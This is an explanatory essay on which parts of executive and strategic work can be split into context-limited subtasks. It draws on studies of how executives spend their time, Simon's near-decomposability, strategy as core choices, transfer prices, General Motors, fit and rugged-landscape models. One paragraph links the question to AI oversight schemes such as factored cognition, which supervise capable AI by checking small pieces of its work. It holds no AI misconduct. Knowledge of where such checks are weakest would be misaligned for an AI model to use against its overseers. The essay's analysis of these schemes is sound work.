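# Which parts of executive and strategic work resist being split into subtasks with limited context

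## What executives do and what it means to split their work

Executives set an organization's direction, divide its money and staff among competing uses, and settle conflicts that departments cannot settle themselves. Strategic work is the part of this that deals with choices, such as which products to sell or what kind of factory to build, that commit the organization for years and narrow many smaller choices. Large organizations long ago split most of their other work into subtasks. An accountant can close the books without knowing the firm's plans for Brazil, and a programmer can often fix a bug from a one-page description. It is much less clear how far executive work can be split in the same way, and which parts of it get worse when the people or AI systems doing them see only a small piece of the whole.

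The question has become practical. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports on a survey in which executives were twice as likely as rank-and-file workers to trust AI more than themselves. It helps to know what executives do all day before asking what they could hand over.

### Records of executives at work

For decades the standard description of management came from the French industrialist Henri Fayol, who wrote in 1916 that managers plan, organize, coordinate and control. Henry Mintzberg, a doctoral student at MIT in the 1960s, thought he could learn almost nothing from this description. In *The Manager's Job* he imagines an executive who hears that a factory has burned down and suggests supplying customers through a foreign subsidiary, and he asks which of Fayol's four activities this is. To find out what managers do, he spent a week observing each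 of five chief executives, who ran a consulting firm, a teaching hospital, a school system, a technology company and a maker of consumer goods. He published the results in 1973 as *The Nature of Managerial Work*.

Mintzberg's *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work* (1970) explains how he logged every piece of mail and every conversation, and developed his categories as he watched. He argued that categories chosen in advance could only reflect what their designer already believed about managers. He observed the five executives for 202 working hours. Scheduled meetings took 59% of that time, desk work 22%, unscheduled meetings 10%, telephone calls 6% and walks around the building 3%. About half of all activities lasted less than nine minutes, and one in ten lasted more than an hour. The executives spent 40% of their conversation time exchanging information and only 21%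 on strategy and negotiation.

Mintzberg had meant to sort the activities by function, such as marketing or manufacturing, but found that he could not. A monthly report with both sales and production figures belonged under several headings. A meeting to end a quarrel between two manufacturing executives concerned both manufacturing and personnel. One eighteen-minute meeting between two people covered fifteen topics. If the work has natural divisions, they do not match those on the organization chart. Decades later, Mintzberg (2023) made a stronger claim in *The Inescapable Conundrums of Managing*, writing that the parts of managing are "not added up, but blended together".

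That claim is stronger than five weeks of observation can support. A jumbled day may mean that the job is inherently mixed, or only that nobody had sorted it. But the jumble does not seem to be peculiar to the five people he chose. *Mintzberg was Right!*, a replication that followed four other top managers for a week each, supported his findings in all important dimensions.

*How CEOs Manage Time* (Porter and Nohria, 2018) provides a much longer record than Mintzberg's fieldwork did half a century earlier. It followed 27 chief executives of large companies, with average revenue of $13.1 billion a year, for thirteen weeks each. Their assistants coded their time in fifteen-minute blocks, day and night, for a total of nearly 60,000 hours. On average, the executives worked 62.5 hours a week and attended 37 meetings a week, which took 72% of their working time. By subject, reviews of business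 units and functions took 25%, people and relationships 25%, strategy 21%, and organization and culture 16%. A fuller breakdown from the World Economic Forum (2018) adds operating plans and mergers at 4% each, professional development at 3%, and crises at 1%. On average, executives spent 43% of their working time on their own stated agendas and about 36% reacting to events.

Porter and Nohria conclude that chief executives "can't hand off everything", because every group with a stake in the company wants some direct contact with them. Yet chief executives also cannot make, or even approve, most of the company's decisions. They can set a strategy, a structure and a routine of reviews that help other people decide well. On this account, much of the job is making it possible to divide the rest. Some of the recorded hours were also habit. In follow-up discussions, Porter and Nohria found that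 certain executives, often former chief operating officers, sat in on reviews that their deputies could have run. The 27 executives had all attended a Harvard workshop for new chief executives, so they are not a random sample, and new chief executives may well spend more time than others getting to know people.

The largest of the three studies covered more executives in less detail. For *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance* (2020), Bandiera, Prat and colleagues telephoned 1,114 chief executives of manufacturing firms in six countries, or their assistants, every day for a week. They recorded 42,233 activities and noted the type and length of each, whether the executive had planned it, how many people took part and which functions those people came from. The average executive spent 70% of the time interacting with others and most of the rest travelling or preparing for those interactions. Few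 executives often met with insiders and outsiders together. Bandiera and colleagues remark that if the chief executive connects the firm to its customers and bankers, he or she typically does so alone.

Bandiera and colleagues then used a statistical method, first developed to find topics in texts, to identify two patterns of activities that tend to occur in the same diaries. "Managers" visit plants and meet one-on-one with people from production or suppliers. "Leaders" spend their time with other top executives and in meetings that mix several functions. The method scores each executive between these two extremes. Among firms with similar labor, capital and other features, a score one standard deviation closer to the leader end was associated with 7% higher sales. Firms that appointed a leader had not performed differently beforehand, and the improvement took about three years to appear.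 This suggests that the executives were doing more than adapting to firms that were already strong.

It would be easy to read this as proof that somebody must bring the functions together in one room. The authors' own model points elsewhere. It fits the data best if some firms need leaders and others do equally well with managers, and if 17% of firms have the wrong kind. So the need for cross-functional work at the top varies from firm to firm. (A manager who sees production in the morning and a supplier in the afternoon still carries both conversations in one head, of course. The diaries do not record what happens there.)

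The three studies establish that executives spend most of their working time in contact with other people (78% in Mintzberg's sample, including calls and walks), but not that the work has to be done that way. Time records describe one way of arranging the job, and the arrangement varies. The London School of Economics' *The CEO Time Use Project* summarizes a study of 65 companies in which chief executives who had a chief operating officer or similar delegate spent less time with insiders. Bloomberg Opinion's *CEOs have to go to lots of meetings* compared Mintzberg's executives with Porter and Nohria's and found that the earlier group worked 40.4 hours a week and started 32% of their contacts, while the later group started 51% of their meetings. The samples are tiny and the measures differ, but this much variation means that at least some parts of the job can be arranged differently.

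### Terms for divided work

Suppose a chief executive is thinking of buying a rival company and asks a lawyer whether the competition authorities would object. The lawyer gets a page of instructions and the market shares. The lawyer's work is a *context-limited subtask*, a piece of work that someone does while seeing only that piece and a short brief. *Context* is everything a worker, human or AI, knows about the whole task while doing a part of it. Unlike the lawyer, the chief executive knows that the board is still unhappy about the last acquisition and that the rival's best engineers are loyal to its founder.

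An *interface* is whatever passes between the parts of a divided task, such as a brief, a price, a budget, a specification or a summary. In this case, it is the page of instructions and the memo that comes back. A *handoff* is the moment when one worker passes work, and what they know about it, to another. This case has two handoffs, one in each direction, and something can be lost at both.

*Interdependence* is how much the best choice in one part of a task depends on the choice or the facts in another. If the authorities would make the buyer sell off a factory, the right price changes, so the legal question and the valuation are interdependent. They are much less interdependent if the lawyer's answer is a flat yes or no whatever the price. Interdependence is easy to confuse with context, which is a property of the worker rather than the task, because a worker with plenty of context can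 cope with interdependence without noticing it.

After the lawyers, bankers and engineers have reported, somebody still has to decide whether to buy. The *residue* is the set of judgments that remain once everything separable has been handed out. It might take months of thought or only require a signature.

### A product and a plant

A firm has to choose between a standard and a custom product, and between a mass-production and a flexible plant. Its profit depends on the combination.

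| | Mass plant | Flexible plant |
|---|---|---|
| Standard product | 10 | 5 |
| Custom product | 4 | 14 |

The firm starts with the standard product and the mass plant, and earns 10. A product manager chooses the product and a plant manager chooses the plant, and both want the firm to earn as much as possible. Switching only to a custom product would cut profit to 4, and switching only to a flexible plant would cut it to 5, so neither manager switches. Each decision is correct given the other manager's current choice, but the firm keeps earning 10 when it could earn 14 by making both changes.

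Whether the custom product is better than the standard one depends on the plant. Switching from standard to custom changes profit by 4 − 10 = −6 with a mass plant and by 14 − 5 = +9 with a flexible plant. The gap between these figures, 9 − (−6) = 15, is a measure of how interdependent the two choices are. If it were zero, the switch would change profit by the same amount whichever plant the firm had, and two managers who never spoke could find the best pair by each improving their own half.

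Real decisions are more complicated, because ten choices with two options each make 1,024 combinations and executives don't have a table of the profit from each. But the small case is enough to distinguish things that people tend to conflate when they call a decision indivisible.

### Why a task may stay whole

When the parts interact, as they do in the table, managers cannot decide them in isolation, but one person does not necessarily have to decide them all. If both managers see all four figures and have five minutes to talk, they will move together to 14.

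The problem is harder when the context cannot be passed on. Suppose the figure of 14 rests on what the head of the firm has picked up over years of conversations with customers. She can write down the figure, but she may be unable to write down what the plant manager would need to judge how flexible the plant has to be, or to notice that the figure is out of date. In *Managerial Work*, a 1971 article on the same five executives, Mintzberg observed that most of a manager's information "is never documented" and that managers prefer to receive it by word of mouth. This does not show that the information could not be documented, since some of it may never have been worth writing down.

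Some decisions also need a person to answer for them. Both managers may know the whole table and agree on the flexible plant, but the board will still want a person who made the decision and whom it can dismiss if the plant stands idle. Porter and Nohria write that chief executives remain accountable for all the work of their organizations and cannot delegate the response to a crisis. The response they describe is largely being visible, showing concern and holding people together. AI has made it harder to tell who holds this kind of responsibility. Sugue (2026), in *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*, reports that 37% of 775 leaders surveyed by the Conference Board, a business research organization, said ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear.

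The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Where parts of the work interact, the workers need to see more of one another's work. Where context is too hard to pass on, the person who has it must do the work or at least be present. Where someone must answer for the result, other people can split the analysis as finely as they like, as long as a named person accepts it at the end. People often confuse these cases when they argue about executive work. For example, a chief executive must answer for an acquisition, but that doesn't mean the chief executive must have done the valuation.

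### Four answers

One answer is that executive work can be split if the right information passes between the parts. The two managers went wrong because nothing passed between them, and an instruction, a price or a budget might have given them all the information they needed. On this view, most decisions that seem indivisible could be split if someone designed a good brief for each part.

The opposing answer is that some judgments, called integrative judgments, need the whole picture because their quality depends on weighing facts from several parts of the work together. Mintzberg leaned toward this view in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rounding out the Manager's Job*, where he wrote that people had to be able to see the job "in one place" before they could deal with its parts. If he is right, a brief with enough information for such a judgment would no longer be short.

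Others would say that authority stays at the top, meaning the right to decide and the duty to answer for the result. Staff, consultants or machines could then work out which option is better, and the executive's own contribution would be to commit the firm to it. This view could hold whether all of the analysis can be split or none of it can.

The newest answer is that a fully informed system, meaning a single AI system with all the information that bears on a decision, could do the work without splitting it. Firms divide work partly because one person can read and remember only so much. A fully informed system could take in the four figures along with the customer calls and engineering reports behind them, so the firm would not need two managers who each have half the information. People who give this answer can agree that integrative judgment is real but deny that it has to be human.

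AI safety researchers care whether executive work can be split because some plans for supervising very capable AI systems depend on cutting hard work into pieces small enough to check. One such plan is factored cognition, which Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes as combining small, mostly context-free contributions from workers who do not know the big picture. If executive judgment cannot be split this way, such plans would be weakest for some of the decisions where mistakes do the most harm.

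## The case that executive work can be split

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how finely people can divide their labor. Dessein and Santos (2006) point out in *Adaptive Organizations* that many economists consider the need to coordinate specialists a more important limit. People who believe that executive work can be split accept this but reply that coordination often takes little effort. The product manager and the plant manager, for example, were each missing only one piece of information.

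### Watches, safes and rooms

Herbert Simon, a professor of administration who also helped found AI, gave the most general version of the argument in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who make watches of about 1,000 parts each and are often interrupted by customers phoning. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces when he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch. When the phone rings, he loses only the group he is working on.

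Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time either man adds a part. Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without interruption, which has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 43 in a million. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies (100 small groups, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. Simon estimated that Tempus loses 20 times as much work per interruption and needs 20,000 times as many attempts per finished assembly, while Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to finish. Since 20 × 20,000 ÷ 111 is about 3,600, he concluded that Tempus takes roughly 4,000 times as long. This somewhat overstates the difference, because it counts only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, when a successful one takes ten. Tempus actually picks up about 2.3 million parts per finished watch and Hora about 1,170,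 so the ratio is nearer 2,000.

The two watches are equally complicated, but Hora does better because his unfinished work keeps its value when he puts it down. The same property lets one worker hand a piece to another. A lawyer's opinion on whether the authorities will allow a merger is a stable group of parts because it stays useful to whoever picks it up next.

Simon's other example, about finding an answer, is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, he will need only about 500, because he can solve each dial separately. In the product-and-plant table, the feedback from changing one decision at a time can be misleading. Changing only the product to "custom", which is the right setting, lowers profit from 10 to 4. Anyone applying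 Simon's argument to firms therefore needs a reason to think that most of a firm's decisions are not like this.

His reason was that most complex systems are *near-decomposable*, meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak between parts. His example was a building with perfect insulation on the outside, good insulation between the rooms, and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After a few hours the cubicles within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ, and after several days the whole building has the same temperature. Each room's short-run behavior is therefore almost independent of the other rooms. In the long run the other rooms matter only through their average temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to track the whole building.

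Simon thought a firm's departments were like rooms in a building. Most people in an organization deal with one superior and a few subordinates and colleagues, so departmental boundaries limit interaction much as walls limit the flow of heat between rooms. If he was right, the firm's head can work from one or two figures per department and ignore what happens at each desk.

Simon also admitted that near-decomposability is "a rather strong property" that hardly any imaginable system would have. His evidence about organizations concerns who talks to whom, but two departments may rarely talk even though the best choice in each depends on the other, as with the product and the plant. A firm can also be near-decomposable while its chief executive's job is not, because the problems that cross departments are the ones that tend to reach the top. Simon had to allow for a similar exception when he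 described the economy as near-decomposable, since consumption has strong links to most other parts of it. His argument explains why a firm can hand out most of its work, but it explains less about the problems that are left.

### Passing up the rare problems

Managers have long followed the rule that subordinates should handle routine matters and bring them only the exceptions. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, modeled when this makes sense. Workers face both common and rare problems, and anyone can learn to solve any kind with effort. A stuck worker can ask someone else, but this takes the other person's time. When it is hard to find out in advance who can solve what, a hierarchy is a natural solution. Production workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the others to specialists, who in turn pass on what they can't solve.

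How much each layer should learn depends on the cost of learning compared with the cost of communication. If 50 workers can each solve 80% of the problems they meet, and teaching one person the remaining 20% costs $5,000 a year, teaching all 50 would cost $250,000. Alternatively, the firm could pay a specialist $150,000, spend $5,000 on teaching her, and have the workers bring her whatever they cannot solve. If each question takes her a tenth of the time a worker spends on a problem, the questions fill 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 full-time job, and the firm saves $95,000. If each problem takes twice as long to explain, the firm needs two specialists, who cost $310,000, and it should train everybody instead. Workers should therefore know less and ask more often when communication is cheap or learning is expensive.

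On this account, a chief executive is the last specialist in the chain. Part of the job does look like this, and the account also helps identify work that should never have reached the top. When some of Porter and Nohria's chief executives sat in on reviews that their deputies could have run, they were spending their time on common problems. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, one of whom built the original model, report in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies* that early empirical studies have confirmed many of the main implications of such models. But the research they survey covers matters such as wages, productivity and trade, and does not test whether managers can pass strategic problems up a hierarchy one at a time.

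There is reason to doubt that executive work can be split. The Harvard Business School economist Van den Steen (2012) notes in *A Theory of Explicitly Formulated Strategy* that in Garicano's model, an organization does well if it solves many problems, and solving one takes only time or resources. The solution to one problem does not change the solution to the next. The product manager and the plant manager would have no exception to report, so a firm that relied entirely on management by exception would keep earning 10 indefinitely.

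### A few choices that guide the rest

When people complain that an organization has no strategy, Van den Steen observes, they usually mean that its decisions make sense separately but not together. *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (2013) therefore defines a strategy as "the smallest set of (core) choices to optimally guide the other ...". The published version (2017) changes "guide" to "guide (or force)". His later article *The Strategy in Competitive Interactions* (2018) applies the same definition to rival firms, which may not want to be guided.

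He derives the definition from a game. A project involves many choices, and a different person makes each of them. The project's revenue is

Π = Σ αₖIₖ + Σ γₖₗIₖₗ

where Iₖ equals 1 if choice k is right on its own and 0 if it is wrong, and Iₖₗ equals 1 if choices k and l fit each other and 0 if they do not. The weights αₖ and γₖₗ measure how much each of these things matters. Everyone knows the weights, but at the start nobody knows which options are right or which ones fit together.

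A strategist moves first. She can investigate any of these unknowns, at a cost, and then announce as many choices as she likes. Next, each participant gets fairly reliable information about his own choice and how it fits with certain others. Finally, the participants all choose without seeing one another's choices. If the strategist announced nothing, each participant would pick the option that was best on its own, because he could not predict the choices his own should fit with. Van den Steen proves that her equilibrium announcement is an optimal strategy by his definition, though he concedes that this follows directly from how he set up the game. His results about which choices she announces, and how few, are more informative.

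In the product-and-plant example, the head of the firm needs to announce one choice, "custom". The plant manager knows that with a custom product a mass plant would earn 4 and a flexible plant 14, so he picks the flexible plant without needing to know anything about customers. Nobody has to enforce the announcement, because once the product manager expects a flexible plant, he also prefers custom, which earns 14, to standard, which would earn 5. The head of the firm doesn't need the full table either. To pick the product, she only has to know the most the firm could earn with each one, 10 for standard and 14 for custom, and the plant manager could send her those two numbers.

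Announcing "flexible" would have worked equally well here. In a real firm the product is probably the better choice to announce, because suppliers, sales staff and repair shops can also plan around it. This reflects Van den Steen's main test of a strategic decision, which is that it interacts strongly with many others. It also helps if the decision is likely to last, since people gain little by adapting to something that may change next month. The decision must also be hard to guess. "Maximize shareholder value" is a poor strategic choice because everyone expected it anyway, whereas a decision to stay out of an attractive market can guide many people. Ryanair's decision to fly only short routes interacts strongly with many others. A plane on short routes spends more of its time on the ground, so quick turnarounds matter more, and the passengers care little about food. A catering manager who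 knows only that the flights are short and that turnarounds must be quick can work out that the airline should drop meals.

Some very consequential decisions fail the test because they don't guide other decisions. An airline can lose a lot of money by hedging its fuel costs badly, but the hedge doesn't help anyone decide which customers to pursue. A decision also isn't strategic just because the firm can't undo it. Van den Steen argues that irreversible decisions need guidance more than they provide it. Around 1985, for example, the brewer Coors was considering a large, irreversible investment in an East Coast brewery, which made sense only if Coors meant to sell nationally. The choice between being a national or a regional company should have guided that decision and the others.

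Even a strategist who doesn't know which direction is best can help a firm if it matters enough that the firm's decisions fit together. Van den Steen considers one who cannot investigate anything and just commits the firm to a direction. The direction is no better than a random one, but everyone else can adapt to it. He suggests that this is why managers of young technology firms often describe their strategies as bets. Such a bet works only if people believe management will stick to it.

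His example shows how few core choices can be enough. A project has 1,000 choices that all interact equally, each fit is worth five times as much as a choice that is right on its own, and everyone's information is accurate. If the participants all want the best result for the project, the strategist needs to announce just one choice. If each participant cares only about his own task, six or seven are usually enough, provided that investigating is free.

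This is the strongest theoretical result in favor of splitting executive work, but it depends a good deal on the model's assumptions. Each choice in the 2013 model has infinitely many options, so two announcements will practically never point to the same one, and each participant fits his choice to at most one other. Van den Steen says he could not solve the model otherwise. A real plant manager may have to fit the plant to the product, the workforce and the loan agreement at once. In the earlier version of the theory, where each choice has only two options, a strategy is worth less when the interactions between choices conflict, because even the best plan is then a compromise. The theory is also meant for decisions that a firm makes once or very rarely. For repeated decisions, Van den Steen expects the firm to set up permanent channels of communication.

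### Prices between divisions

A price is one such channel. Suppose two divisions share a machine that runs 80 hours a week. The first division values its next hour at 60 − a dollars, where a is the number of hours it already has, and the second values its next hour at 80 − b, where b is the number it already has. Head office knows neither formula. It proposes a price per hour and asks each division how many hours it wants. At $20 they ask for 40 and 60 hours, which is more than the machine can run. At $40 they ask for 20 and 40, which would leave the machine idle for 20 hours. At $30 they ask for 30 and 50, which adds up to 80.

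That is the best possible allocation. Each division now values one more hour at $30, so moving an hour from one to the other would gain nothing. The hours are worth $1,350 to the first division and $2,750 to the second, or $4,100 together, compared with $4,000 if head office had given each 40 hours. Each division needed one number from outside and never saw the other's figures, and head office needed only the sum of their requests.

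Firms use prices like this when one division sells to another. Stanford GSB's *Use Weighted Averages to Determine Transfer Pricing* traces the standard rule to a 1956 analysis by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Under that rule, the price should be the market price or, if there isn't one, the marginal cost, which is what the selling division spends on making one more unit. The article adds that the rule doesn't account for how little head office may know, or for taxes. A carmaker might put a low price on its German engines to report more of its profit in a country with lower taxes, and its German managers might then feel cheated out of their bonuses. The same price affects both taxes and bonuses, and managers in the buying and selling divisions want different things from it.

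Prices have a more basic problem with all-or-nothing choices. Suppose that the first division now has a single project that needs 60 machine hours and is worth $3,000, and the second has one that needs all 80 hours and is worth $3,600. There is room for only one. The second is worth more in total, but it is worth only $45 an hour, while the first is worth $50. At any price below $45 an hour, both divisions want to go ahead, and together they ask for 140 hours. At any price between $45 and $50, only the first goes ahead, so the firm gets the less valuable project and 20 idle hours. No price leads to the right choice, so someone has to compare the total value of the two projects.

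Many strategic choices are like this, because a firm can't build a tenth of a flexible plant as a trial. The economist Paul Milgrom wrote in a research grant summary that when there are fixed costs or indivisible goods, prices do not in general lead to an efficient result, and whole firms can get stuck. He added that strong reinforcement between the choices can sometimes help in finding a more centralized way out. For the custom product and the flexible plant, the way out is the announcement. Head office could also reach the same result by paying a bonus for choosing the custom product, but it would have to know the right answer before setting the bonus.

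### General Motors

Large companies were combining these methods decades before economists modeled them. The usual example is General Motors, one of four companies at the center of the historian Alfred Chandler's *Strategy and Structure* (1962). William Durant built it by buying carmakers and parts makers, which he largely left alone. When car sales collapsed in 1920, the divisions held far more materials than they could use. Durant lost control of the company, and his successors adopted a plan by Alfred Sloan, who became president in 1923.

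Sloan's plan made General Motors a multidivisional firm, in which each division is responsible for its own products and has its own engineers, factories and sales staff. The company was divided by product line, such as Buick and Cadillac, rather than by function, such as engineering and sales, so most of what Simon would call the strong interactions stayed inside a division. Head office distributed capital and judged the divisions by their return on it, a single figure that summarized how each was doing. In 1921 the company also set a series of price ranges, from $450–600 at the bottom to $2,500–3,500 at the top, so that its cars would stop competing with one another. This was a core choice in Van den Steen's sense. An engineer at Chevrolet who knew his price range could design a car without knowing what Cadillac was planning.

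The work at General Motors was already divided under Durant, and the trouble was that his divisions were independent. In *The Visible Hand* (1977), Chandler argued more generally that a company with many units and no managers to coordinate them was little more than a federation. It might save a little on information and transactions, but it could not become more productive. The General Motors case therefore supports splitting work only when somebody has designed the split.

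Some details of the General Motors example fit this case less well. In the early 1920s, head office wanted the car divisions to adopt an air-cooled engine from the company's research laboratory. The divisions' engineers doubted that it was ready, and the argument lasted about two years. In 1923 Chevrolet had to recall the few cars it had sold with the engine. Head office could not settle whether the engine was ready with a price range or a target for return on capital, because the answer depended on both the laboratory's knowledge of the engine and the divisions' knowledge of building cars. The sociologist Robert Freeland later argued from the company's records that Sloan often brought division heads into strategic decisions, although the textbook version of his system keeps them out.

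### Choosing the core choices

Somebody had to draw up the price ladder, just as Hora had to think of a watch built from subassemblies of about ten parts. The more careful defenders of splitting accept that someone must pick the core choices and design the interfaces, and that this person needs more context than anybody else. But they claim that the job is small and comes up rarely. In Van den Steen's example, the strategist settles less than 1% of the choices, and a good set of divisions may last for decades.

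Management writers have listed what a strategy should specify. One well-known list is the firm's objective, scope and advantage over competitors. Van den Steen interprets such lists as a record of which core choices have usually been enough in the most common situations. A firm in a common situation could start from the list and investigate only those items.

But someone may need to know a lot to find even a few core choices. The strategist in the game can stop after six or seven investigations because she is told at the start how much each choice matters and how strongly each pair interacts. With 1,000 choices, there are 499,500 pairs. A real chief executive isn't given this information, though she might be able to assemble it from short reports by people who each understand a few of the pairs. If she can't, because each report makes sense only to someone who already knows most of the others,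 then finding the core choices is the part of the work that cannot be split.

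## The case that some judgments need the whole picture

EBSCO's *The Functions of the Executive by Chester Irving Barnard* describes the telephone executive's 1938 book as shifting attention from individual workers' motives to the organization as a whole. Barnard wrote that the essential part of an executive's work is "the sensing of the organization as a whole", together with the situation around it. *Conceptual Skill* (2009), a post that quotes this line, explains it as seeing how the functions of a business depend on one another and how a change in any of them affects the rest. Barnard thought this sensing was closer to art than to science, and he gave little reason why one person had to do it. Later writers gave better reasons, though some of those reasons support a weaker claim than his.

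### Fit

Porter argued in *What is Strategy* (1996) that companies succeed because their activities fit together, rather than because they do one or two things well. Southwest Airlines flies only Boeing 737s on short routes, serves no meals, assigns no seats and does not transfer bags to other airlines. Each of these choices helps it turn a plane around at the gate in fifteen minutes. Porter says that "everything matters" to Southwest's success, rather than one key factor.

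His examples vary widely in how much context they require. The simplest kind of fit is consistency with the overall strategy. Vanguard, which sells low-cost investment funds, pays no commissions to brokers, advertises little and ties employees' bonuses to cost savings. The head of advertising can follow the instruction "keep costs low" without knowing how the funds trade.

Activities can also reinforce one another. Neutrogena sells soap to luxury hotels, which let the company keep its own packaging because dermatologists recommend the soap. Guests who try the soap are more likely to buy it later at a drugstore. A manager who saw only the hotel accounts would probably undervalue them, because some of the benefit shows up in another manager's sales.

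Porter's most demanding kind of fit involves trading effort in one activity against effort in another. The clothing chain Gap could keep its shelves full by holding more stock in its shops or by delivering more often. It chose to restock basic clothes almost daily from three warehouses, and sold through its inventory seven and a half times a year, versus three or four for similar retailers. A shop manager told to avoid empty shelves would want a bigger stockroom, and a warehouse manager told to save on trucks would want fewer deliveries, so both could do their jobs well and the company would still get the balance wrong.

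Porter concludes that fit is hard to achieve because it requires integrating decisions across many independent units. His best-known example of failure is Continental Lite, a low-fare service that Continental Airlines started in imitation of Southwest while still offering full service on other routes. Continental could not afford the usual travel-agent commissions on its low-fare flights, but it needed the agents for its full-service flights. It cut commissions on all its flights and made its frequent-flier program less generous. This angered both the agents and the full-service passengers, and the airline lost hundreds of millions of dollars.

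Continental Lite shows how strongly two parts of a business can interact. It is weaker evidence that anyone lacked context, since the executives who made these compromises ran both services. Porter also picked his examples after he knew how they turned out. He named Toys R Us as a company that won by building the best system of activities in its industry, but it went bankrupt in 2017.

### Which decisions interact

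Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018), in *What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, use this sort of interaction to define strategic decisions. They call a decision strategic if it is interdependent with the firm's other current decisions, with the decisions of outsiders such as rivals and suppliers, or with later decisions. They prefer this to definitions based on how important a decision seems or what trade-offs it presents.

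Their *Special Issue Introduction* (2018) describes how Elfenbein and Sterling apply such criteria to hiring. Most hires are not strategic, but some interact with other activities, provoke rivals or are hard to reverse, and these need a different kind of attention from managers. A firm may then have to choose between the best individual and the best fit. A recruiter can rank individuals from their files, but to judge fit she has to know the team and what the firm wants it to do next.

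If "strategic" means "interdependent", strategic decisions are hard to split almost by definition, and what matters is how many of an executive's decisions are interdependent. Job titles and meeting agendas are a poor guide to that. Leiblein and colleagues report that Lovallo and Sibony found it useful to distinguish decisions that firms wrongly call strategic from strategic decisions that nobody labels that way.

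### Complementary choices

Economists call two choices complementary if doing more of one raises the return from doing more of the other. The custom product and the flexible plant are complementary, but neither manager can discover this alone. To see why, suppose the profits in that example come from the following revenues and costs.

| | Revenue | Cost in mass plant | Cost in flexible plant |
|---|---|---|---|
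| Standard product | 30 | 20 | 25 |
| Custom product | 40 | 36 | 26 |

The product manager, who knows only the revenues, can see that a custom product would bring in 10 more, but not whether it would cost 6 more or 16 more. The plant manager, who knows only the costs, can see that making it in a flexible plant would raise costs from 20 to 26, which looks bad on her budget. To know that "custom" is worth announcing, somebody has to combine the revenue and cost figures for the same choice of product and plant, and compare the resulting profit of 14 with the present profit of 10.

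A clerk could combine the departments' answers, because that only means subtracting costs from revenues. The hard part is knowing which combination of choices to ask about. With two choices that have two options each, the clerk can check all four combinations, but the departments won't work out revenues and costs for all 1,024 combinations of ten such choices.

Complementarity sometimes makes the search easier. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), in *The Economics of Modern Manufacturing*, used it to explain why manufacturers were moving from mass production to flexible equipment, quick responses to the market and new forms of organization at about the same time. If every choice complements the others, a change such as cheaper programmable machinery pushes them all in the same direction. Each department can then tell which way to move, even if it can't tell whether it is time for a large change.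 Their method also works for all-or-nothing choices. But *A Review of the Empirical Literature on Complementarities in Organizations* notes that complementarities can also block change, because altering one part of a system may require altering most of the others.

Milgrom and Roberts used the term *design attributes* for features where people know in advance how the parts must match, and where a mismatch does more harm than a slightly wrong plan. For example, the rowers in an eight-person boat know that they must pull together. A fairly good shared rhythm works better than eight individually perfect ones, so one person should call the stroke. The work is extremely interdependent and the decision should be central, but the person making it needs very little information, not the whole picture.

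Foss (2001), in *Misesian Ownership and Coasian Authority in Hayekian Settings*, draws a similar lesson from a model by Bolton and Farrell. When people urgently need to act together, it can be better for one person to pick a mediocre plan at once than for everybody to wait for a good one. In the model, relying on a central planner is attractive when the private information she lacks matters little. A firm's habit of centralizing decisions in an emergency is therefore weak evidence that the person in charge understands more than her subordinates.

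Firms can also divide work so that one manager sees all the parts that must fit together. Qian, Roland and Xu (2005), in *Coordination and Experimentation in M-Form and U-Form Organizations*, consider a company that makes two models of truck. A better transmission requires changes to the engine, and if the engine and body no longer match, the truck won't run. If one manager is responsible for all the engines and another for all the bodies, the head of the company must match them using both managers' reports. If each report has an independent 90% chance of being right, both are right only 81% of the time. If each manager is instead responsible for one whole model, she sees both the engine and the body and doesn't need a report to match them.

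The two models may then end up with different transmissions, and the company loses the savings from sharing one. This loss is much smaller than the loss from trucks that don't run. A manager responsible for a whole truck can also try the new transmission on her own model before the other adopts it. She needs to understand the whole truck, which takes much less context than understanding the whole company. But whoever grouped the work this way had to know which mismatches would be expensive.

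### Rugged landscapes

We can picture each possible combination of a firm's choices as a place on a map, with profit as its height. A firm that changes one thing at a time, and keeps the change only if profit rises, walks uphill until no single change raises profit. That place is called a local peak, and a much higher peak may lie elsewhere.

Management scholar Daniel Levinthal brought this picture into his field in 1997, using the NK model from evolutionary biology. *N* is the number of choices, each with two options, and *K* is the number of other choices that affect how much each choice contributes to the firm's performance. The contributions are random numbers between 0 and 1, and performance is their average. When a choice changes, that choice and every choice that depends on it get new random contributions.

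If K is 0, the choices don't interact, and ten people who never talk will together reach the highest point on the map. At the other extreme, with N = 10 and K = 9, every change alters all ten contributions, so a combination tells you nothing about its neighbors. A combination is then a local peak if it happens to be the best of eleven unrelated values, its own and those of its ten neighbors. The chance of that is 1 in 11, which makes about 1,024 ÷ 11 ≈ 93 local peaks on average. Piecemeal search will usually end on one of the lower ones. Between these extremes, the number of peaks tends to grow as K rises. (The product-and-plant example is a tiny landscape with N = 2 and K = 1. It has one peak at 10 and another at 14.)

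Levinthal found that firms following the same rules from different starting points ended up on different peaks, which helps explain why firms in one industry stay different. Jan Rivkin showed in 2000 that finding the best combination of choices belongs to a class of problems with no known method that is always fast. A rival that copies most of a complicated strategy but gets a few choices wrong may still do badly.

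This is strong evidence against optimizing one choice at a time, but it doesn't show that a person who sees everything will do well. Thirty choices make more than a billion combinations, and no chief executive can compare them all. The random contributions also make the model harsher than most industries, where executives can learn from patterns and from other companies. Van den Steen discusses an extension of the model by Ghemawat and Levinthal, who set some choices at their best values and left the rest to imperfect search. This worked quite well even on very rugged landscapes, especially when they set the most central choices. But it required knowing the best values of those choices, which the modelers could look up.

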